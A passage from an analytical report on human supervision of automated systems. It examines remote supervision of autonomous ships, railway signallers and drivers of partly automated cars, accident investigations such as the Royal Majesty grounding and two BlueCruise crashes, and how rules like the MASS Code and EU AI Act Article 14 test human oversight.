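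Six visits of ten minutes fill the whole hour, so there is no time left for an alarm, a telephone call or a break. Each ship also goes without a visit for 50 minutes at a time. If a problem without an alarm starts at a random moment and leaves a window of $w$ minutes to act, the chance that a visit overlaps it by at least $d$ minutes is

$$p = \frac{v + w - 2d}{60}$$

where $v$ is the length of a visit. For the fishing boat, $v$ and $w$ are both 10. The chance that she looks at ship four at all during those ten minutes is 20 in 60, or one in three. If she needs three minutes to understand the scene and turn the ship, it falls to 14 in 60, or 23%. And she still has to notice the boat.

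Alarms show the operator which ship needs attention, but two alarms can overlap. Suppose ship two raises an alarm at 21:00 that takes eight minutes to deal with. At 21:03, ship four raises one, ten minutes before a collision. The operator turns to ship four at 21:08, with five minutes left. If taking over needs one minute, four minutes remain to respond. If it needs several minutes, as the survey about merchant ships suggests, there is almost no time to turn the ship. If the first alarm had taken 15 minutes, the operator would not have turned to ship four until two minutes after the collision.

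How often this happens depends on how many alarms the ships produce. If each of the other five raises alarms at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and an alarm takes $h$ hours to handle, the chance that a second one arrives during the first is

$$p = 1 - e^{-5\lambda h}$$

If an operator monitors six ships, each ship raises one alarm per eight-hour shift, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to handle, the chance that a second alarm arrives while the operator is handling the first is about 14%. This would produce nearly one overlap per shift, which is clearly too many. If each ship raises one alarm per week, the chance is only 0.7%, and a workstation staffed around the clock would have two or three overlaps a year. A centre with 100 ships would still have about 40 a year.

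These figures are probably optimistic because they treat alarms as independent. Bad weather can affect several ships together, a communications fault can affect all of them, and six ships with the same software may have the same weakness. But many alarms will be minor, and the operator can pass an alarm to a colleague. The colleague starts with little idea of what has been happening on that ship, so the centre needs spare people who can understand the situation quickly, as well as enough people on average.

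MacKinnon and colleagues describe six MUNIN scenarios that tested overlapping alarms, in which one or two ships raised yellow flags, red flags or both while the operator also answered radio calls. They conclude that the tests were mostly successful and that the hypothesis of six ships per operator "cannot be declined", though failing to reject a hypothesis in a small test is weak support for it. They also say that the control room needs more research before real use. The tests of remote manoeuvring were not fully successful.

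One operator has not yet supervised six unmanned ships in practice. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the Norwegian company Massterly began a trial in February 2026 in which an operator ashore supervised three ships at once. All three still had bridge crews aboard, and the operator said that talking with them made the arrangement work. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one person could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. One operator may be able to supervise six ships on a quiet ocean if there are few alarms and enough colleagues in reserve, but a fixed round of ten-minute visits is a poor way to catch a problem that raises no alarm.

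### Who took part, and what they could do

The experiments are hard to combine because they tested different people and gave them different powers to act.

| Study | Participants | Problem they faced | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 26 seafarers | One turn against the rules, no collisions | Trust ratings after each run |
| Veitch and colleagues | 32 gamers and navigators | One event with an alert, then one without | Performance when intervening |
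| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 34 navigators | Traffic information to interpret | Awareness, workload and task performance |
| Palbar Misas and colleagues | 60 navigation students, in groups | False satellite positions | Time to notice, and opinions |
| Conceição and colleagues | 110 people, mostly naval, then 33 in a simulator | Meeting an unmanned vessel | Manoeuvres, and confidence in autonomous ships |
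| Christensen and colleagues | 5 people, 3 with no boating experience | A staged alert | A takeover they had instructions to make, and interviews |

Only Veitch and colleagues' second event and the false satellite positions required people to find a problem without an alarm. Both happened in short exercises, so participants had more reason to expect trouble than an operator has after months of uneventful watches.

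The Delft experiment recorded trust in the most detail, but its participants could not touch the controls. Veitch and colleagues have the best evidence on intervention, but they varied the working conditions rather than people's trust in the system. None of the six experiments shows whether supervisors who trust a ship's software less will step in sooner when it is wrong.

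## Operators at work and accident investigations

Researchers can avoid several weaknesses of experiments by observing operators who have supervised automation for years. These operators are used to the system, their mistakes can delay or hurt somebody, and they have no reason to expect a researcher to plant a fault. But the researchers cannot control the conditions or cause a failure, and serious failures are so rare that an observer will probably never see one. Most evidence on real failures therefore comes from accident investigations.

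### Signallers and automated route setting

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) compared trust with intervention among railway signallers in Britain. Parts of the British network have used Automated Route Setting (ARS) for several decades. ARS uses the timetable to set a route for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are late. It doesn't show which route it will set next, so signallers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They can switch ARS off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route themselves before it does. They rarely switch it off altogether, but they often intervene briefly.

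The researchers visited eight workstations in four signalling centres and observed each one three times, always from 4:30 to 6 p.m. Every five seconds, an observer noted what the signaller was doing. "Quiet time" covered anything unrelated to signalling, such as reading a newspaper, chatting or making tea. Afterwards the signaller rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I trust ARS". The 24 sessions involved 21 men, all with at least five years' experience of the system.

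| Activity | Average share of time | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 48% | 16% | 73% |
| Quiet time | 22% | 4% | 66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3% | 23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1% | 19% |
| Communicating | 8% | under 1% | 21% |

Even the signallers with the most quiet time never stopped watching for long. The longest quiet spell at a desk was 4 minutes 35 seconds, and nobody left his desk for more than three minutes. By contrast, the plan for six ships per operator would leave 50 minutes between visits to each ship.

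Balfe and colleagues also recorded whether signallers sat up or sat back while monitoring. They sat back slightly more often, and sometimes intervened straight after doing so, which suggests they were still taking in information. Alternating between the two postures may be a sensible way to save effort over a shift. But posture is only a rough sign of attention, and the observers admitted they could not tell how much signallers noticed while sitting back.

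To relate this behaviour to trust, the researchers compared the three signallers at each workstation, who had faced nearly the same traffic, and sorted them into low, medium and high groups for each activity. The analysis included 19 people, after excluding repeat visits and two disrupted sessions. The eight who intervened least trusted ARS more than the five who intervened most, and agreed more that they understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, that it gave information about its intentions, and that they could rely on it. The frequent interveners were more likely to call it unpredictable. Signallers with a lot of quiet time found ARS easier to understand and were more willing to assume it was right when they were unsure. The amount of monitoring was unrelated to any of the answers.

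There is some evidence from real operators, which the ship experiments could not provide, that those with less trust in automation step in more. The evidence is weak because the main comparison involves thirteen men. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three activities, and 57 tests would produce about three significant results by chance. They found nine, all in the direction they expected, so the overall pattern is probably real. But none of the nine would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, so it is unclear which statements matter.

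It is also unclear how stable the differences between signallers are. Balfe and colleagues attribute them mainly to the individual, but of the three men they happened to observe twice, only one behaved almost identically both times. Another behaved differently, partly because the trains were disrupted. The third intervened far more on one day than on the other, although he was at the same workstation and everything reportedly ran smoothly on both days.

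They conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, whereas laboratory studies have found the opposite. This seems too strong. All the signallers used the same software and largely agreed that it did well in normal running and badly during disruption, so their answers about competence could do little to distinguish one group from another. Laboratory experiments find an effect of reliability because experimenters deliberately vary it. Reliability could matter most when comparing different systems, and understanding when comparing people who use the same one.

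The study treats every intervention as disuse of the automation, but a signaller who overrides ARS because he can see a delay coming may be supervising it well. Nobody recorded whether the interventions helped, so the results don't show which signallers should have intervened.

### Drivers in partly automated cars

Many more people now supervise partially automated cars than railways. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies, with 1,482 participants in total, that compared manual driving with SAE level 2, where the driver must still watch the road. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

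Mental workload was practically the same in both modes, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, so supervising a car apparently does little to reduce it. Participants did rate automated driving as less demanding when they had a side task in both modes, but not when they had none.

Drivers looked at the road less and at other things more when the automation was on. This difference was larger, at 0.51 standard deviations, and did not depend detectably on whether the study used a real road, though only six of the 17 samples came from real-road studies.

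The results for side tasks, such as texting, depend much more on the setting. Overall, drivers did slightly more of them with the automation on (0.28). The increase was large in the three simulator samples (0.76) but small and not significant in the seven road samples (0.11, 95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.29). The overall effect comes mostly from the simulator studies, where drivers faced no risk of a real crash. Vasta and Biondi also found signs that journals had published positive results on side tasks more readily than null ones.

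Drivers may behave better than usual if a researcher is in the passenger seat. Vasta and Biondi state that a researcher was present in every study but one, which can hardly be true of the studies that lasted for months. In one of these long studies, Dunn and colleagues (2021) collected at least a year of data on 150 drivers in two groups. With the automation on, the 30 drivers in the smaller group did more visual and manual side tasks and spent more time looking away from the road. The 120 drivers in the larger group showed neither increase. A second long study followed 19 drivers for up to a year. With automation, they did no more side tasks overall, but they browsed on their phones more and their longest glances away from the road were longer.

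Long exposure to automation therefore does not settle how much it distracts drivers. If drivers choose when to switch it on, they may choose easy stretches of motorway, where they would be more tempted to pick up a phone even without automation. An average can also hide where a particular driver is looking when a car has stopped in front of him, which matters most for safety.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

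In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a report on two crashes of this kind. The report concerns Ford's BlueCruise, a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. A camera on the steering column tracks where the driver is looking. A driver who looks away from the road for five seconds receives an alert.

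One evening in February 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked. Above 65 miles per hour, the Ford's cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford wanted to avoid sudden braking for road signs and bridges. The owner's manual did not mention this. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency braking system to recognise a stationary car in such conditions, so it was entirely up to the driver to spot the Honda.

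The driver had several cues that the Honda was ahead. The road was straight and lit, the Honda was in view for about twelve seconds, and at least some of its lights were probably on. A car ahead had swerved around it, although he may have been looking away at the time. He told police that he had often glanced at the navigation screen to find a charging station. In the last five seconds, he looked at the road three times, for one second in total.

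The camera system classified the driver as attentive. A 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart its five-second timer. In the last 30 seconds, he had received two alerts and, by the NTSB's calculation, had spent between 14 and 20 seconds looking away. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, now expects a warning after ten seconds of looking away within any 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. A system built to that standard would probably have warned him again.

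The NTSB concluded that the driver failed to respond because of distraction caused by over-reliance on the automation. The gaze data and earlier alerts make this fairly convincing, though drivers also stare at navigation screens in cars without automation. The NTSB also named two contributing factors, the car's inability to detect the Honda and the place where the Honda had stopped, possibly because its driver was drunk.

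In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing the drivers of both. The Ford's driver had been drinking, and an image from the camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a man in the same position in another car of the same model and had him look at a phone, the system recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. Its record that the driver's eyes were on the road before the crash is therefore weak evidence that she was watching the road.

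At the speed limit, she could have seen the stopped car for about eight seconds instead of five, if no traffic blocked her view. The NTSB again named over-reliance in the probable cause, along with alcohol, possible effects of cannabis, and likely phone use. It could not interview her, so we can only guess what she believed about the system. A drunk driver looking at a phone could easily have hit the cars even without automation.

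Ford told CNN, in a story carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This statement is compatible with the criticism of BlueCruise's design. The cruise control and the camera system both worked as Ford had designed them, even when the camera system counted a fifth of a second as attention. The San Antonio crash was a systemic failure in Skraaning and Jamieson's terms.

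### When the alarm stays silent

The drivers in these crashes had a poor warning system, whereas crews in older accidents at sea and in the air relied on a warning that had worked well until then. In 1980, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry described how people can come to use a backup alarm as their main check, a pattern they called primary-backup inversion.

The NTSB used this idea to explain the crash of a Northwest Airlines jet on take-off from Detroit in August 1987, which killed 156 people. The crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. They were supposed to check these themselves, with an automatic warning as a backup, but the warning system had no electrical power and did not sound. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the crew had apparently relied on the warning instead of making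 the check. "Apparently" matters here because a crew that simply forgot the check would have left much the same evidence.

Better evidence for the inversion comes from the Royal Majesty, a cruise ship that left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. Its autopilot followed a programmed track, using GPS positions to correct for wind and current. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and compass heading. It chirped for one second, displayed the abbreviations "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen, and kept sending positions.

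The receiver marked these positions as invalid, but the autopilot did not read that mark. Its manufacturer had not expected a GPS receiver to send anything except satellite positions. The autopilot therefore stopped correcting for the wind, which pushed the ship sideways at about half a nautical mile an hour. After 33 hours the ship was 17 miles off its track.

The autopilot also had a loud alarm for bad position data. It made its own dead-reckoning estimate $d$, compared this with the receiver's position $g$, and sounded the alarm if

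$$|g - d| > 200 \text{ metres}$$

This test was reasonable while the antenna worked. Once the cable came loose, $g$ was also a dead-reckoning estimate, based on the same compass and speed, so the difference stayed close to zero however far the ship drifted.

The officers were supposed to verify that the ship was following its track. The master had them plot its position on the chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS receiver, so the chart repeated the error. A second receiver on the bridge, which used the land-based radio stations of the Loran-C system, was giving good positions. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers' positions and found them about a mile apart, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked them. The depth alarm, which might have given up to 40 minutes' warning, was still at its harbour setting of zero.

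Several other cues came on the last evening:

- **About 18:45**: the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, some 15 miles away from the right one. Glare from the sun kept him from confirming it by eye.
- **About 20:30**: a lookout reported a yellow light, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The second officer, who was now on watch, acknowledged the reports and did nothing.
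- **About 21:45**: the master asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy. He had not, but he said that he had.
- **Shortly after 22:10**: a lookout reported blue and white water ahead. The second officer again took no action.
- **22:25**: the ship ran aground on a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt.

The second officer later explained he had reported the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought the radar might have missed it. This is unusually direct evidence of reliance, since he believed the display even though the buoy was missing.

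The crew also had some reason to trust the alarm. Their GPS had often given bad positions for a few minutes at a time, and when it did, the map jumped and the alarm usually sounded. Officers had learned by trial and error how to deal with this. They had never seen a GPS failure that left the map steady and the alarm quiet. Their trust was well calibrated to the failures they knew, like that of the trainees who learned to watch for missed alarms but still accepted wrong diagnoses.

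The NTSB gave the probable cause as the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge, the company's failure to train them in it, deficiencies in its design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. In a recommendation letter, the NTSB (1997) described "error-inducing deficiencies" in the design. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* criticised this analysis for stressing automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". This is unfair, because the report criticised the officers' watchkeeping at length, but the magazine has a point about the second officer. Any watch officer should investigate unexpected lights and report a missing buoy, whatever equipment he has.

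A shore operator would be worse placed than the second officer. Her chart, her alarms and the ship's steering could all depend on one position receiver, and she would have no lookouts to tell her about red lights.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators study a voyage because it ended badly. They may find over-reliance in most accidents, but this does not show that over-reliance makes accidents more likely. For that, one must also know how common it is on voyages that end well. If $R$ means that the supervisor was over-relying and $C$ that there was a crash, then over-reliance multiplies the risk by

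$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(C\mid \text{not }R)} = \frac{P(R\mid C)}{1-P(R\mid C)} \times \frac{1-P(R)}{P(R)}$$

Accident reports can only provide an estimate of $P(R\mid C)$, the share of crashes that involve over-reliance. If that share is 80% and supervisors over-rely on half of all trips, a crash is four times as likely with over-reliance as without it. If they over-rely on 80% of all trips, a crash is equally likely either way. Estimating $P(R)$, the share of all trips with over-reliance, requires observing ordinary work. One of the British signallers spent 66% of his session on quiet time without an accident. If two trains had collided, the report would probably have mentioned his newspaper or his chat with a colleague.

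Investigators don't hear about every crash, either. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The module that should have stored what the car's sensors detected had recorded nothing about the crash, and no federal rule required it to.

Most successful rescues leave no record. The driver who swerved around the Honda in San Antonio appears in the investigation only because the Ford hit the Honda moments later. The Royal Majesty's officers had handled bad GPS data many times, but investigators learned this only after the one time the officers failed. Anyone who judged human supervisors by accident reports alone would greatly underestimate how often they notice problems.

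Hindsight also makes cues look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that the Royal Majesty was 17 miles off course reads the lights and the missing buoy as a series of warnings. For the crew, hours of apparently normal navigation separated some of these cues, and the radar target had appeared at the expected time, bearing and distance. The NTSB allowed for this in one case. Fishermen had radioed a cruise ship that evening and given its position, but that position was so far from where the second officer thought he was that the investigators considered it reasonable for him not to respond.

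Investigators can guard against hindsight by looking for someone else who faced the same hazard without knowing the outcome. In San Antonio, the driver ahead had seen the Honda in time, which is some evidence that an attentive person could, but it does not show how many other drivers would have.

### Complacency as a label for blame

Critics of the word "complacency" object that it names the failure without explaining it. When an operator misses something that looks obvious afterwards, the investigator infers that he relied too much on the automation, then gives over-reliance as the reason he missed it. This circular reasoning does happen. The NTSB writes that in some of its earlier investigations of level 2 crashes, it determined disengagement from the driver's lack of response to obvious hazards.

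The label may also stop an investigation too early. If investigators name an operator's attitude as the cause, the remedy is to tell operators to pay attention, which leaves the loose cable, the alarm that could not sound and the lack of training uncorrected. *On Your Watch*, an article on ship's bridges, retells the grounding of the Royal Majesty with emphasis on the automation's role and examines how designers could make such systems better team players.

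The objection holds against any finding of complacency based only on the outcome. It is weaker when there is separate evidence of what the person checked, such as the computer's log in the life-support experiments. The concept of complacency also leads to predictions that could prove false. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people miss more faults when reliability is constant and they have other tasks, which a mere label for missed faults would not have predicted.

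By this standard, the evidence of excessive trust is much stronger for San Antonio and the Royal Majesty than for Philadelphia and Detroit. The San Antonio evidence includes gaze data and two alerts from before the crash, and the Royal Majesty evidence includes the second officer's testimony. In Philadelphia and Detroit, alcohol, a phone or a forgotten checklist could explain what happened without any excessive trust in a machine.

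A finding of over-reliance need not put all the blame on the operator. The NTSB also held the Royal Majesty's owner and the design of the ship's bridge responsible. But even well-documented complacency needs an explanation. The officers may have stopped comparing the GPS and Loran-C receivers because the comparison had never revealed a problem in more than three years. It is more useful to find that they did not compare the receivers than that they were complacent, because a company can require the comparison and a designer can make the autopilot do it.

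## What regulations require of human oversight

Most rules on human oversight require the supervisor to have certain equipment, information or training, but don't specify how to show that she can catch a mistake. Few require proof that supervisors carry out their checks, as a regulator would if it made a shipping company prove that its officers compare two position receivers. It helps to compare the rules by what has to be shown, who has to show it, and what evidence counts.

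### The MASS Code

The rules closest to ship four's case are in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July for cargo ships under SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea. The Code is not mandatory, and nearly all its provisions use the word "should". Anyone seeking approval for a ship has to convince the country that registers it (the flag state) that the ship will be as safe as a conventional one.

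Under the Code, the applicant describes "modes of operation" rather than using the IMO's four degrees of autonomy. The description covers whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated, whether people are aboard, who or what carries out the function, how it is supervised and by whom, and where they all are. The mode can change during a voyage. Ship four's record could have one entry for collision avoidance in the open ocean, where the software acts and the operator ashore supervises, and another for docking, where the operator steers.

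The Code grades each function separately and keeps the crew's location apart from the machine's role, which answers two objections to the older scales. It also defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. These are the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished in 2000. But the Code has no scale for supervision, so two companies could both write "supervised by the remote operator" when one means that she approves every turn and the other means that she gets a message afterwards.

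### What the Code expects of operators

Under the Code, crew and remote operators should be able to understand the system's output, verify its decisions as appropriate, and override it. The override should be simple, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. Operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control, but the Code does not specify a length of time.

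Its most demanding provision is that operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Nobody supervising six ships could meet this requirement literally. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, supervising three vessels was enough to make performance worse. A flag state will probably have to treat the provision as a goal and decide how close an operator must come to it.

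The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. Each ship needs its own document on minimum safe staffing, and a centre that runs several ships needs a plan for sharing out the watches, which every flag state concerned must approve. In the Code's example, adding a second ship to a centre approved to control one may require a review of the assumptions behind the approval. A company therefore could not count on moving from one ship to six without new evidence. In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to control the affected ship until the emergency ends. If a shore operator watching six ships were one of them, someone else would have to watch the other five.

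Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may be ashore only if nobody is aboard. If the company put two sailors on ship four to handle the ropes, the master would have to join them. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking over.

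Remote operators should have at least the qualifications that STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, requires for their role. They should also be trained in remote operation and demonstrate that they can do the job. A flag state may extend the watchkeeping rules to people ashore by treating the remote operations centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, one delegation thought there was too little experience of such centres to decide whether this was justified. That concern seems fair, because so much of an ordinary watch depends on being aboard.

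### The evidence an applicant has to provide

The approval process runs from preliminary design through testing to final approval and operation. Two provisions deal directly with how people will perform. First, the applicant submits a summary of how tasks are divided between people and machines, which should allow the flag state to evaluate the operators' expected workload. Second, remote operators should take an active part in validating the system in "real-case scenarios" before certification. Simulation can contribute to the tests but should not replace full-scale trials.

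The test plan should cover high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, faults and fallback states (the predefined states a ship enters when it can no longer stay within its limits). These items mostly concern how the system behaves, and none requires the applicant to measure whether an operator notices an error that raises no alarm. An applicant could arguably meet the provision on validation by having operators try the controls and collecting their opinions of the screens.

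The Code also does not mention automation bias or over-reliance, and its provision on "unintended bias" is about software. Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction, but the committee decided to consider the proposal later, according to the IMO report. The Code allows flag states to request further information, so a flag state can ask for evidence about trust or missed failures, but it will have to choose the measures and the pass mark.

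The Code does more to address failures that a machine can recognise. An autonomous system should detect whether it is operating within its design conditions, and the operator should receive an alert if a critical system is outside those conditions or about to leave them. This is close to Rødseth's constrained autonomy and has the same weakness when the software cannot detect a boat.

### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

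According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the Maritime Safety Committee is due to start work in December 2026 on a framework for an "experience-building phase", in which countries try out the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory code follows in 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) schedules the December meeting for the 14th to the 18th. IMO's road map, annexed to the committee's report, includes regular summaries of the data and an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough, which could change the final date.

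The committee plans the same path for training standards, with guidance during the experience-building phase and mandatory standards later. Until the standards are mandatory, flag states may each accept quite different evidence that an operator is competent.

The experience-building phase could supply a record of ordinary operation, which accident reports cannot. The Code already expects ships to keep logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions. If countries also report how many hours operators supervised, how often they took over, and which problems they caught in time, researchers could estimate how often supervision works. If countries report only incidents, the data will again leave out successful interventions. The committee has yet to agree on what data to collect.

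### An ore carrier with nobody on the bridge

A plan for a very large ore carrier shows what an approver would have to judge. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes an agreement between shipowner Polaris Shipping, shipbuilder HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, navigation company Avikus and classification society ABS to study how the ship could sail with an empty bridge in low-risk conditions, such as an open-ocean passage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* mentions safety and fewer working hours as possible benefits.

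Polaris will use data from real operations, including crew response times, to set the boundary between human and automated operation. Avikus will define how the navigation system should work, Hyundai will look at changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review the concept independently and identify gaps in the rules. The project will produce a technical publication and does not yet involve approving a ship.

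The approver first has to know what "low-risk" means in numbers. The Code suggests a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles as an example of a traffic limit. Even a limit of zero could be too weak. If the ore carrier is doing 14 knots and a container ship approaches head-on at 20, they cover six nautical miles in less than 11 minutes. An officer who is asleep when the alert sounds may not be ready by then.

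The required warning distance is

$$d = v\,(T_{MR} + T_A)$$

where $v$ is the closing speed, $T_{MR}$ is again the longest response time, here including the way to the bridge, and $T_A$ is the time the ship then needs to get clear. If these times are 15 and 5 minutes, the alert has to come at 11.3 nautical miles. A large ship that broadcasts its position may well be detectable at that distance. A yacht or a wooden fishing boat that broadcasts nothing may not be, and then the officer on call gives little or no protection. The approver would have to judge the software's ability to avoid small craft as if there were no human supervisor at all.

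The time an officer already on the bridge takes to respond is not evidence of how long a sleeping officer would need. The alert also has to allow for slower responses than the average. If officers take eight minutes on average but one in twenty takes 15, it has to allow at least 15 minutes. The approver also needs to know what the ship will do if nobody responds. Slowing down may be acceptable in an empty ocean, but the Code calls for evidence that a fallback state will not itself create an intolerable risk.

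The MASS Code leaves the collision regulations in force, and they require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing at all times. Somebody must still decide whether cameras and microphones satisfy that rule when nobody is watching or listening.

The plan has an advantage over the shore operator's arrangement because it doesn't depend on anyone watching a screen for hours while nothing happens. Officers would also keep some of their skills by still navigating by hand in busy waters. On the IMO's old scale, the ship would probably be at degree 1, along with ordinary ships whose crews use an autopilot, but the Code's modes of operation would at least record that the bridge is empty.

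### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a general rule for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) reprint the article's text in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

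Oversight has to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The article does not specify a scale for autonomy or a method for deciding what is commensurate. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to implement. For a control room, the provider might build in a display that marks every detected vessel, or identify a limit on the number of ships per operator for the deployer to apply.

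The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do the following, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of their possible automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

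For certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people, two competent people must normally also confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

The provision on automation bias is unusual, since the MASS Code has no equivalent. But awareness of the bias is a weak safeguard. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, even the trainees who had seen an aid fail were prone to accept its wrong diagnosis later.

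The stop button is also less useful on a ship in a busy strait than in software that ranks job applicants. The article requires the system to halt in a safe state, so the provider would have to show that such a state exists.

Article 14 does not apply directly to most of the machines in this field. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, marine equipment, cars, aircraft and trains stay under their own product laws. When the European Commission makes new rules on AI under those laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. For ship four's collision-avoidance software, Article 14 therefore indicates what future marine rules may contain, but the manufacturer cannot cite compliance with it in place of marine approval.

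The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. A provider should check the amended text before relying on any of these dates.

### Older practice in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear regulators have gone further in specifying how to test operators. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, use a guide called NUREG-0711 to review the human factors work behind a control room's design. The guide is not a regulation, but an applicant who does not follow it will have to justify another method.

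The guide includes integrated system validation, a test of the whole control room and its crew. Crews who resemble the plant's future operators work through scenarios in a realistic simulator. The designers should not serve as participants, because they know the system too well. The scenarios include normal operation, accidents, and failures of instruments and displays. The applicant sets criteria for acceptable performance beforehand, then measures plant performance, crew performance, workload, and situation awareness. The applicant has to address any problems found in the test.

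This is much stronger evidence than a training certificate, mainly because the crew can fail. Like the Halden experiments, it is limited by the small number of crews and by participants expecting something to go wrong. A nuclear plant can also afford it more easily than a small ferry company can.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems into three levels by the role they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, for instance by analysing information or supporting a decision. Level 2 systems work in teams with people and can also make and carry out decisions under human direction or supervision. Level 3 systems are advanced automation, and people have little or no part in their individual decisions. The guidance covers Levels 1 and 2. The objectives an applicant has to meet, and so the evidence a system needs, depend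 on its level.

Article 14 is vague about how oversight should match autonomy. This scale is somewhat more specific, but it has the same weaknesses as other scales. An aid that only recommends a turn might count as level 1, yet an operator who accepts every recommendation within two seconds is hardly making the decision. A classification based on the design documents would miss this, so the applicant would have to observe real use.

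| Rule | Status | Who provides the evidence | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASS Code | Voluntary, with a mandatory version planned for 2032 | Whoever seeks approval for the ship | Task allocation, qualifications, operators' part in validation |
| Article 14 | Law, but indirect for ships, cars and aircraft | Mainly the provider | No specific test |
| NUREG-0711 | Guidance for NRC reviewers | The applicant for the plant | Crew performance in a simulator, against criteria set beforehand |
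| EASA's AI guidance | Guidance | The applicant for approval | Depends on the level of human involvement |

### Checklists or experiments

Langer and colleagues describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. Their article is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but the choice between the two ways applies equally to the MASS Code.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the supervisor knows about her tendency to overtrust AI, that she has had adequate training, and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort and can reveal serious omissions. It would quickly expose a case like the one in Schmitz and Braun's interviews, where a man felt in control of an underwater vehicle that no stop signal could reach.

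A system can also pass a checklist and still fail in use. The Ford in San Antonio had gaze monitoring, alerts and a brake pedal, so an auditor could have ticked all three items. The checklist would have caught the problem only if somebody had thought to include an item on how long a driver must look at the road before the timer restarts. Langer and colleagues point out more generally that requirements can be added without end, in ever finer detail.

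Competency checklists for operators have the same weakness. The UK government's *RO Competency Tables*, which cover remote operators, include defining key terminology under monitoring the safety of remote operations. A candidate can demonstrate this through one or more of approved training, simulator training, practical training and an examination. An examination can test vocabulary well, but a supervisor who knows every term may still fail to notice a boat. The MCA's *MGN 703 Information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* describes the UK's national standards for certification, training and competence as work in progress.

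Alternatively, experimenters can record whether supervisors who monitor the system for a set time detect its errors, intervene when necessary, and override it correctly. They can also compare arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation or two shift lengths. These tests show whether oversight works, at least under test conditions.

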